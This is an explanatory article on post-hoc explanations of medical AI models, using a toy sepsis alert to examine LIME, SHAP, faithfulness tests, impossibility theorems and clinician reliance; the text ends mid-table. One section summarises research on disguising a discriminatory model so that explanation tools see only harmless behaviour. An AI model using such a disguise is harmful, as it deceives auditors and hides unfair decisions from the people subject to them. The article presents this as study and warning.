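# Post-hoc explanations of deep models in medicine: what they show, how clinicians use them and how to test them

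## What it means to explain a deep model's prediction

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction produced after the model has made it. A separate procedure may supply the account, or the model may describe its own output. In medicine, such explanations accompany deep models that estimate a patient's risk from records, mark suspicious areas on a scan or suggest a diagnosis from a photograph. A feature score estimates how much one input contributed to the prediction. A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most, and a written explanation, usually from a language model, gives reasons in ordinary language. All of them are meant to help a clinician decide whether to act on the model's output. Whether they help depends partly on how well they match what the model computed and partly on what clinicians do after seeing them. Good results on one do not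 guarantee good results on the other.

### A sepsis alert and its weights

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. Treatment works best early, when sepsis is hard to spot, so some hospitals use software to detect it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, COMPOSER uses routine laboratory values, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medication to score a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, a warning appears with the model's "top reasons" when the nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can respond that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment is under way, or that they will notify a doctor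 immediately.

Take a simplified version of this alert, with roughly the proportions that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, gave for COMPOSER: 40 clinical variables go in, pass through a layer of 40 units and then a layer of 25, and come out as one number between 0 and 1. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the notation of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, the whole computation is

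H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X stands for the patient's measurements, H₁ and H₂ for the activations (the numbers that the two layers produce for this patient) and Y for the risk score. The stacked layers make the model deep. Nobody chooses the weights: a training procedure adjusts them, over many past patients, until the scores fit the record of who developed sepsis.

Even this toy network has 2,625 weights (40 × 40, plus 40 × 25, plus 25), and the models in hospital use can be far larger. An engineer can print every weight and recompute any score exactly, but still cannot tell from the printout why the alert went off. No single weight stands for fever or for falling blood pressure. The effect of a unit's weight on heart rate depends on the unit's other 39 inputs, which affect where the sum falls on the curve, and on all the later weights that carry the result to the score.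 The same weight can therefore raise one patient's score and barely change another's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe every part of a network without error and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still not understand the network, which is an odd position for a science. One reason, according to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, is that the obvious parts, such as single units and weights, often have no clear function of their own. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis, which argues that researchers with better tools can now make sense of most individual units in modern image and language models. If that holds up, deep models are less opaque than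 the field has assumed. Even then, it would take work to explain one patient's score from a catalogue of what the units respond to, and a nurse reading that patient's chart doesn't have the catalogue or the time to use it.

### Post-hoc or built-in, local or global

To explain predictions, a developer can either add a post-hoc explanation to a deep network without changing it, or build a model whose own steps a person can read. The second approach gives a built-in explanation, which comes directly from the steps the model uses to reach its prediction. A sepsis model, for example, might be a short points table that gives two points for a temperature above 38.3 °C and three for low blood pressure, and triggers an alert at five. The reasons for an alert are the rows that scored points.

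Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for building models that are interpretable in themselves. Often, a second, simpler model imitates the network, and people read the imitation as the explanation. One of Rudin's objections is that an imitation that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network for 90% of patients, it misrepresents the network for the other 10%, without any sign of which patients those are.

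A simple model can match a network's outputs while using different inputs, so agreement between them does not show that the simple model explains the network. Suppose the sepsis network responds to temperature and ignores heart rate. Fever and a fast heart rate usually occur together, so a simple rule based on heart rate could agree with nearly all the alerts, and the screen would show "heart rate" as the explanation. But if a feverish patient were taking beta blockers, which keep the heart slow, the network would raise an alert and the rule would not. Rudin would call the rule's output a summary of the network's predictions, not an explanation.

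Rudin adds that where the data consist of meaningful measurements, as they do here, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes one camp that holds that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and another, which defends post-hoc methods, that holds that any model can be, though faithful explanations are hard to get when the explainer has no control over the model. The same paper warns that several supposedly readable designs later turned out not to give faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that a claim of built-in readability has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc method. A large network with one readable layer might fail tests that the points table would pass easily.

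Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the alert went off for a particular patient. A global explanation concerns the whole model, such as which measurements tend to raise the score across all the department's patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, link the choice to the purpose, with local explanations needed to justify a particular decision and global ones to look for bias. Lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, may be the top reason for one patient's score and hardly affect the next patient's, so a nurse can learn little about a particular alert from lactate's average importance. COMPOSER's top reasons are local and post-hoc, as are most of the feature scores that clinicians see, including those from the popular methods LIME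 and SHAP.

### Faithful, plausible, and causally tested

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate, and the sepsis alert shows why. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about sepsis, so a recent order is informative whatever the result. Shashikumar and colleagues designed COMPOSER's input layer to stop the network from exploiting the timing of measurements in this way. Suppose the toy network has no such safeguard and has learned to raise the score whenever a lactate test is recent. The screen shows "lactate, temperature, heart rate". A nurse would find that list plausible, since it could come from a textbook, but would be misled into taking the alert as fresh evidence of sepsis when much of it reflects a colleague's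 existing suspicion.

Clinical expertise would not expose the error, because knowing about sepsis does not tell a clinician how the network works. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement at all, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also object to scoring explanations against the answer an expert would give, because when a model is wrong, a faithful explanation should show the bad reason behind its prediction.

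Researchers are left with indirect tests of faithfulness. They can replace the supposedly decisive temperature with a normal one and see whether the score falls, or check whether two nearly identical patients with nearly identical scores get similar explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The temperature test, for example, gives a clear result only if temperature affects the score independently of the other inputs, which it usually does not in a deep network. Jacovi and Goldberg think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, since every explanation short of the model itself leaves something out. They would ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

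Knowing the mechanism is a stronger achievement. A mechanism is the internal computation that causes an output, and someone knows it when they can correctly predict what changing a part of it would do. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this with methods that score inputs, which do not examine the activations of the model's internal components. For the toy network, a claim about mechanism might be that unit 7 in the second layer combines signs of infection with falling blood pressure, and that its output pushed this patient's score over the threshold. If so, setting unit 7 to zero and changing nothing else should lower the score from, say, 0.62 to about 0.35. The same change should have little effect for a patient with a high score but steady blood pressure. Researchers can also copy the unit's value from one patient's run into another's, a technique known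 as patching. If the scores do not change as predicted, the claim is wrong.

This does not require tracing all 2,625 weights. Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect one correct way of dividing up a network. They point out that biologists describe mechanisms at the level of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to predict or control. But the account must get the inner steps right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps match the model's, layer by layer. The heart-rate rule nearly reproduces the model's outputs, but its intermediate steps don't match. For large models, full accounts of this kind remain a research aim. A team at Anthropic, which develops language models, pursued one for years, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has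 since turned to work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

A mechanism in this sense is how the model produces its score, not how the disease works. A clinician could understand exactly why a high lactate raises the score and still not know what is wrong with the patient.

### Three questions about one alert

We can ask whether an explanation is true to the model, whether users judge it good, and whether it improves their decisions. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) observes that most papers measure users' understanding, trust and performance. These measures differ from one another, and none of them shows whether the explanation matches the model's computation.

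An explanation can be true to the model without helping the person who reads it. For example, the alert could come with an exact table of how the second layer's 25 activations, each multiplied by its weight, add up before the final curve turns the total into a score. A nurse with six other patients would call the table useless and handle the alert as before.

Now swap the table for a paragraph from a language model that has read the chart but has no access to the network's activations. The temperature is climbing, it reads, the blood pressure is drifting down, and the picture fits an infection. Nurses like it. The network had in fact responded to the timing of the lactate test, so the paragraph is unfaithful. And if it reads just as well beneath a false alert as beneath a correct one, it gives nurses no help in telling them apart and may lead them to act on more of the false ones. (A language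 model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text that it writes before or alongside its answer, raises the same doubt about faithfulness.)

An explanation could improve decisions without being faithful to the model or winning users' approval. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that comes close to this case. It highlights random words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users follow the answers whose highlights look sensible and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A sepsis version might list random measurements under most alerts, and strings of meaningless code under any alert for which a separate program has found stale or missing data. Nurses would call the explanations nonsense if asked, but after a few weeks they would notice that the code tends to accompany false alarms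 and act on that. Their decisions would improve even though the explanations were unfaithful, so better decisions don't prove faithfulness.

To find out whether an explanation is faithful to the model, researchers have to run tests on the model. They can learn whether users approve of it by asking them, but to learn whether it improves decisions they have to watch users decide on cases where the right answer is known. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank evaluations by how close they are to real use, from formal measures that involve no people, through simplified tasks with lay volunteers, to experts doing all or part of the real task. Much of the medical evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or imaged cases outside real care. Human-factors testing goes further and examines how the intended users understand and act on a device in realistic use.

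### When to follow the alert

An explanation can improve decisions only by changing when clinicians follow the model. Appropriate reliance means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance, also called automation bias, is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A nurse may distrust a model's alert but follow it because the ward's protocol requires it, or may trust the alerts in general but override one of them.

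To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses that initial judgment to sort outcomes. Here is its scheme, with underreliance added, for a nurse who at first does not suspect sepsis.

| Nurse's first judgement | Alert | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sepsis, correctly | False | No sepsis | Correct self-reliance |
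| No sepsis, correctly | False | Sepsis | Overreliance |
| No sepsis, wrongly | Correct | Sepsis | Correct reliance on the model |
| No sepsis, wrongly | Correct | No sepsis | Underreliance |

If the nurse already suspected sepsis when the alert appeared, the final decision does not show whether the nurse relied on the alert, because the nurse might have made the same decision without it.

Overall accuracy can hide whether nurses rely on a model appropriately. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts for patients nobody suspected of having sepsis, and 20 of the alerts are correct. A nurse who calls the doctor for every alert catches all 20 septic patients but overrelies on the model 80 times. A nurse who dismisses every alert makes 80 right decisions but misses every septic patient. A third nurse calls the doctor for 18 of the 20 correct alerts (90%) and 24 of the 80 false ones (30%). This nurse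 makes 74 right decisions, fewer than the nurse who dismissed every alert, but is the only one who distinguished correct alerts from false ones. An explanation supports appropriate reliance if it widens the gap between these two percentages. If it raises both together, it has only made nurses more willing to follow the model.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, so asking clinicians whether they rely too much on the alert is unlikely to reveal it. Overreliance can also occur without an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that missing data can produce a low score in a patient without obvious signs of sepsis, which may create false confidence. In that case, the toy system gives the nurse no warning and no explanation to question.

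## How LIME and SHAP score the inputs to a prediction

LIME and SHAP are the two best-known ways of producing feature scores. Both run altered versions of a patient's data through the model, record the outputs and use them to calculate one score per input. Neither needs the model's weights or activations, so a hospital can use either method on almost any model, even one whose maker keeps the details secret. The methods differ in how they alter the data and combine the outputs, and those choices determine what the scores mean.

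### LIME fits a simple model around one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A network may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave almost like a weighted sum for patients who closely resemble the one in question. LIME estimates that weighted sum. For a patient whose risk score from the toy sepsis network is 0.62, the procedure is as follows.

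1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient's record. In each copy, replace a random selection of measurements with stand-in values, and keep a list of ones (measurement kept) and zeros (measurement replaced). For numerical data, some versions add random noise to the measurements instead.
2. Run every copy through the network and note its risk score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the real patient.
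4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to these risk scores, so that errors on close copies count most. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network, x the real patient, z an altered copy and z′ its list of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all the copies. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ a width that the user chooses. If D² is the number of replaced measurements and σ is set so that one replacement halves a copy's weight, a copy with ten replacements has about a thousandth of the original's weight. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any g with more than K inputs, so the user sees at most K inputs.

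LIME does not guarantee that the weighted sum fits well, and no weighted sum will if the network's output is strongly nonlinear even for inputs close to the patient's. The simplified features that stand in for the raw input can also miss what matters. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches of the image on and off cannot reveal that the model responds to the overall tint. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits the altered copies of the input and showing users the result.

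Two runs on the same patient can also give different scores, because the copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the closeness weights to make the method fairly robust to sampling noise. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that rerunning LIME changed the ranking of inputs more than the data change being studied did.

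### SHAP shares out the gap from a baseline

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory. In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the patient's risk score and a base value, which is the network's average output.

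Imagine revealing the measurements one at a time and noting how far the expected risk score moves at each step. The movement credited to fever depends on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The score for input i, called its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

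Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of input scores, only this formula has local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the input scores and the base value add up exactly to the model's output. If the base value is 0.10 and the model outputs a risk score of 0.62, the input scores total 0.52. Missingness means that any input absent from the case gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall. LIME with its usual weights violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

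With 40 inputs there are more than a trillion groups to average over, so software estimates the scores from a sample. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits a regression as LIME does but weights the copies differently. A copy that keeps k of the M measurements gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k measurements from M. The weights are largest for copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the measurements. LIME gives almost no weight to copies that keep nearly none, because they are very different from the patient's actual data.

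The three properties govern how the scores add up and how they compare between models. They do not guarantee that a feature's score shows how the patient's risk score would change if that measurement changed, although many people read it that way.

### Two alerts with the same scores

Suppose two sepsis alerts use only fever and low blood pressure. The AND alert goes off if a patient has both signs, and the OR alert goes off if a patient has either. A patient arrives with both, and the baseline is a patient with neither. The outputs (1 for an alert, 0 for none) are as follows.

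| Signs present | AND alert | OR alert |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 1 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. In the AND alert, fever adds 0 if it comes before low blood pressure and 1 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In the OR alert, fever adds 1 if it comes before and 0 if it comes after, so its value is again 0.5. Low blood pressure also gets 0.5 in each alert. The arithmetic is correct in both alerts, and both get the same explanation, "fever 0.5, low blood pressure 0.5".

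The nurse then finds that the thermometer was faulty and the patient has no fever. Correcting the reading turns off the AND alert but not the OR alert. The scores don't show which rule an alert uses, so the nurse couldn't tell from them alone whether the warning still stood.

Averaging has hidden the interaction between the two signs, which is the part of the output that depends on both together. In the AND alert, each sign contributes 0 alone and the pair contributes an extra 1. In the OR alert, each sign contributes 1 alone and the pair contributes −1, because the second sign adds nothing. SHAP splits the interaction equally, so each sign scores ½ in both alerts (0 + ½ for AND and 1 − ½ for OR). Reporting the interaction separately would distinguish the two alerts. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) develops this approach for inputs that are weak alone and decisive in combination. It also divides each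 interaction according to how the inputs change between the baseline and the case being explained. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of inputs, and 40 inputs already form 780 pairs, not counting larger groups.

LIME can distinguish the two alerts, though the result depends on σ. If replacing one sign halves a copy's weight, LIME scores each sign 0.67 in the AND alert and 0.33 in the OR alert. As σ shrinks, these scores approach 1 and 0, which correctly describe the effect of removing one sign, but they all approach 0.5 as σ grows. LIME also lacks local accuracy in this example. With the σ that halves the weight, its fitted sums for this patient are 0.89 in the AND alert and 1.11 in the OR alert, when the true output is 1 in both. If the screen lists only the names of the top reasons, the explanations for the two alerts look the same whatever the method.

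### What the baseline changes

SHAP gives the two alerts identical scores partly because the baseline patient has neither sign. Other baselines give other scores for the same patient.

| Baseline | AND alert (fever, low blood pressure) | OR alert (fever, low blood pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with neither sign | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A department where 20% have fever and 10% low blood pressure, independently | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.36, 0.36 |
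| A patient with fever only | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

All of these are correct Shapley values, but each compares this patient with a different baseline patient. If the baseline patient also has a fever, fever scores zero in the AND alert, even though the alert would not have gone off without it. A nurse therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret the zero.

When measurements are correlated, SHAP scores depend on how the unknown measurements are filled in. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output for patients who share the known values. Because this is hard to estimate, they allow a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent and fills in the unknown measurements from other patients. Suppose the earlier network that ignores heart rate outputs 1 for fever and 0 otherwise, and that fever occurs in 20% of all patients and in 60% of those with a fast heart rate. For a patient with both,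 the original definition scores fever at 0.6 and heart rate at 0.2, while the shortcut scores them at 0.8 and 0. The original definition gives heart rate a positive score, even though the network never uses it, because a fast heart rate makes fever more likely. The shortcut avoids this, but it requires running the network on combinations of measurements that may never occur in a real patient. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between feature scores to this choice and to the handling of interactions, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree.

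### The impossibility theorems

Changing the baseline separates the AND alert from the OR alert, but this does not work in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of models and almost any baseline, a common kind of feature score may give no information about how the model behaves on inputs close to the patient's.

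The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, requires the inputs' scores to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which calculates scores from the model's rates of change. LIME is not complete, so the theorems do not apply to it.

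A model with one input shows why they hold. If lactate is the only input, completeness requires its score to equal the output for this patient minus the average output over the baseline population. Suppose the patient's lactate is 2.0 and the output and the average are both 0.4, so the score is zero. The output might still be climbing steeply, reaching 0.6 at a lactate of 2.2, or it could be flat all around 2.0. If the steep model stays the same near 2.0 but its outputs for patients with very different lactate values are lowered until the average falls to 0.1, the score rises to 0.3, even though the outputs for this patient and similar patients have not changed.

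Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works in general. For any behaviour near the patient and any value of the score, the class contains a model that has both. Suppose a user tries to tell from the scores whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Call the user's chance of being right *sensitivity* if the output rises and *specificity* if it falls, taking the least favourable model each time. Then

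specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, does as well as any way of reading the scores.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes some cases outside that neighbourhood. If the baseline is the training data, one such case is enough. The theorem does not cover the AND and OR alerts because their inputs take only two values, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. The second assumption is that models in the class can combine the behaviour of interest near the patient with different, piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and SHAP recovers their local behaviour exactly.

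The theorem concerns worst-case models, so the methods might work much better on a trained sepsis network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five datasets of tabular records and three of images. They trained ten networks per dataset, took 20 test cases and moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. This showed them which direction of change raised the output more and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. When used to answer the same two questions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. None of the datasets came from a hospital risk model, so the size of the problem in a system like COMPOSER remains unmeasured.

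Medical researchers have made inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival comparison, although a near-zero value does not guarantee this.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In their example, the question is whether any of ten inputs matters, meaning that a 5% change in it moves the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. The nurse's question about the thermometer can be answered with one query, by entering a normal temperature and seeing whether the alert persists.

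### An attempt to repair Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to fix the SHAP formula instead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, collect small models in which SHAP gives the deciding input a score of zero. One model has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1. When both inputs are 1, A alone determines the output, and changing B would have no effect. Yet the SHAP scores for this case, calculated with all four input combinations weighted equally, are 0 for A and 0.25 for B.

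The proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the expected output, so that v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. An input then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that fixing it never helps to guarantee the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under the new scores and under SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was about zero on images of handwritten digits but 0.84 on one of the smaller datasets, so their report of essentially no correlation is too strong for the smaller datasets.

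The repaired scores still do not distinguish the AND alert from the OR alert. Fixing both signs guarantees the AND alert and fixing either guarantees the OR alert, but the formula again gives every sign 0.5. The underlying list of sufficient sets does distinguish them, and Létoffé and colleagues also use this list as an explanation in its own right. The AND alert has one minimal set, fever together with low blood pressure, whereas the OR alert has two, fever alone and low blood pressure alone. Reducing these sets to one number per input loses that difference. For complex models, software cannot check every possible case, so the guarantee covers only a sample of cases.

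### When explanations disagree

Hospitals that explain the same prediction with more than one method may get different top reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The team also compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches of the image.

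In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they settle such conflicts. Of the 14 who had met the problem in their own work, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it is hard to see a good procedure in the answers. Some practitioners preferred the more recently published method, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which favors plausibility over faithfulness.

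*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are not real disagreements, because methods with different baselines or different definitions of v(S) compute different quantities. This accounts for much of what Krishna and colleagues saw. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same inputs and baseline, and have small enough sampling errors before treating their results as conflicting, but someone reading a list of top reasons on a screen has none of that information. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. For instance, LIME with a large σ and SHAP with a neither-sign baseline both give 0.5 to every sign in both alerts, which would not help the nurse with the thermometer.

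The same method can give different reasons for the same prediction if the model changes. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the top three inputs, and in 8.0% they had none in common. These differences may reflect the models rather than errors in the scores, since two models can use different inputs to make the same prediction, as with the heart-rate rule. But a hospital that switches suppliers may see the reasons change for patients whose predictions stay the same.

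Retraining can have a similar effect. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and also put every input in order. The proof builds on the fact that equally good models can differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on more. If the two inputs are interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank higher, depending on the random starting point of training. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings are global, meaning they describe a model's predictions overall, unlike the top reasons a nurse sees for one patient. They suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties. This gives stable rankings, but they describe the whole family of models rather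 than the single model a hospital runs.

(Caraker and colleagues describe Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They can, and SHAP has both. The theorem limits what a user can infer from such scores.)

Routine data preparation, such as grouping a continuous measurement into bands, can also change SHAP scores substantially even when the trained model stays fixed, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* repeated the comparison with both SHAP and LIME. Banding changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but most cases received a materially different SHAP explanation. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, so a list of top reasons may be less affected than the underlying scores when age in years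 is replaced with age bands.

### Hiding a discriminatory model

So far the failures have been accidental. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, produced one on purpose. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and must let a regulator query it. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of real cases, and the copies are often easy to recognise because they combine values that do not normally occur together. Slack and colleagues trained a separate classifier to spot them. Their disguised model works like this:

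e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) if it looks like an altered copy

where f decides purely by race or sex, and ψ uses only a harmless input. Real people get the discriminatory decision. The explanation software mostly sees the harmless one.

They tested the disguise on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table gives the share of test cases in which a single harmless input replaced race or sex as the top reason. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly discriminatory one.

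| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME matched the discriminatory decisions every time. SHAP was harder to fool, and the models built to do so departed from those decisions in up to a quarter of cases. When ψ used two harmless inputs, success against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the communities data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's local accuracy property, which tends to spread the scores over several inputs. The disguise also fails if the detector cannot distinguish copies from real cases, and race then reappears as the top reason. *SHLIME* (2025) is one of the later attempts at a defence.

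There is no suggestion that any maker of a medical model has done this. But a hospital should not accept a supplier's LIME or SHAP explanations as proof that a model ignores race when it could check the model's decisions on its own patients. The weakness also matters when nobody intends to deceive. An altered copy might combine a newborn's heart rate with an old man's kidney function. Training doesn't teach a network to respond sensibly to such a patient, but LIME and SHAP still use its response to calculate the feature scores.

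### Finding errors and answering narrower questions

The strongest argument for feature scores is that developers can use them to look for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers, a fault the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. They mention a similar problem in medicine, where a patient's ID number can predict the diagnosis because of how the data were assembled.

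*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used SHAP to monitor a hospital model that predicts how long procedures take. It divided the model's error among the inputs, instead of its prediction, so that a rise in one input's score would point to the source of a problem. The score for general anaesthesia spiked for a short period because the hospital's data had been temporarily corrupted, which nobody had noticed.

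The theorems do not contradict these successes. A developer can check a strange score against the raw data, and loses perhaps an afternoon if it turns out to be misleading. A clinician with one patient and a few minutes usually can't make that check. Explanations also don't reveal every fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that when a model receives images unlike its training data, its explanations can look much like those of a model trained on such images. A developer who checked only by eye could miss the problem.

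Feature scores are also reliable for questions that match the calculation. For the points total in the earlier sepsis table, against a baseline of neither sign, SHAP gives a high temperature 2 and low blood pressure 3, the same as in the table. If the question is instead why the alert went off at a threshold of five, and only those two rows are counted, the model becomes the AND alert and each sign scores 0.5. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines another limited question, that of when a small average score across patients justifies dropping an input.

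*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes making this matching of question and method explicit. In its framework, evaluators specify the decision, the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine which action is best, and the payoff. For a developer repairing a model, the payoff is how well the repaired model predicts new cases. For the nurse with the sepsis alert, the decision is whether to call a doctor, and the explanation's scores are worth showing only if they lead to a better decision than the chart and the risk score alone.

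## Clinicians' ratings of explanations and their dosing decisions

Testing whether feature scores lead clinicians to better decisions is expensive, so developers more often ask clinicians what they think of the scores. A few doctors or nurses look at example cases and rate how well they understood the explanation, how much they trusted it and how useful they found it. Studies that recorded both ratings and behaviour have found little connection between the two, so a high rating is weak evidence that an explanation changes clinicians' decisions for the better.

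### What the scales ask

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare user studies and classified each measure by what participants were asked, regardless of what the original researchers had called it. The most relevant measures are below, with the main gap in each.

| Measure | Studies (of 82) | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | Whether users who say they understand could predict what the model would do |
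| Trust | About 30 | Whether the model deserves it, and whether users follow the advice |
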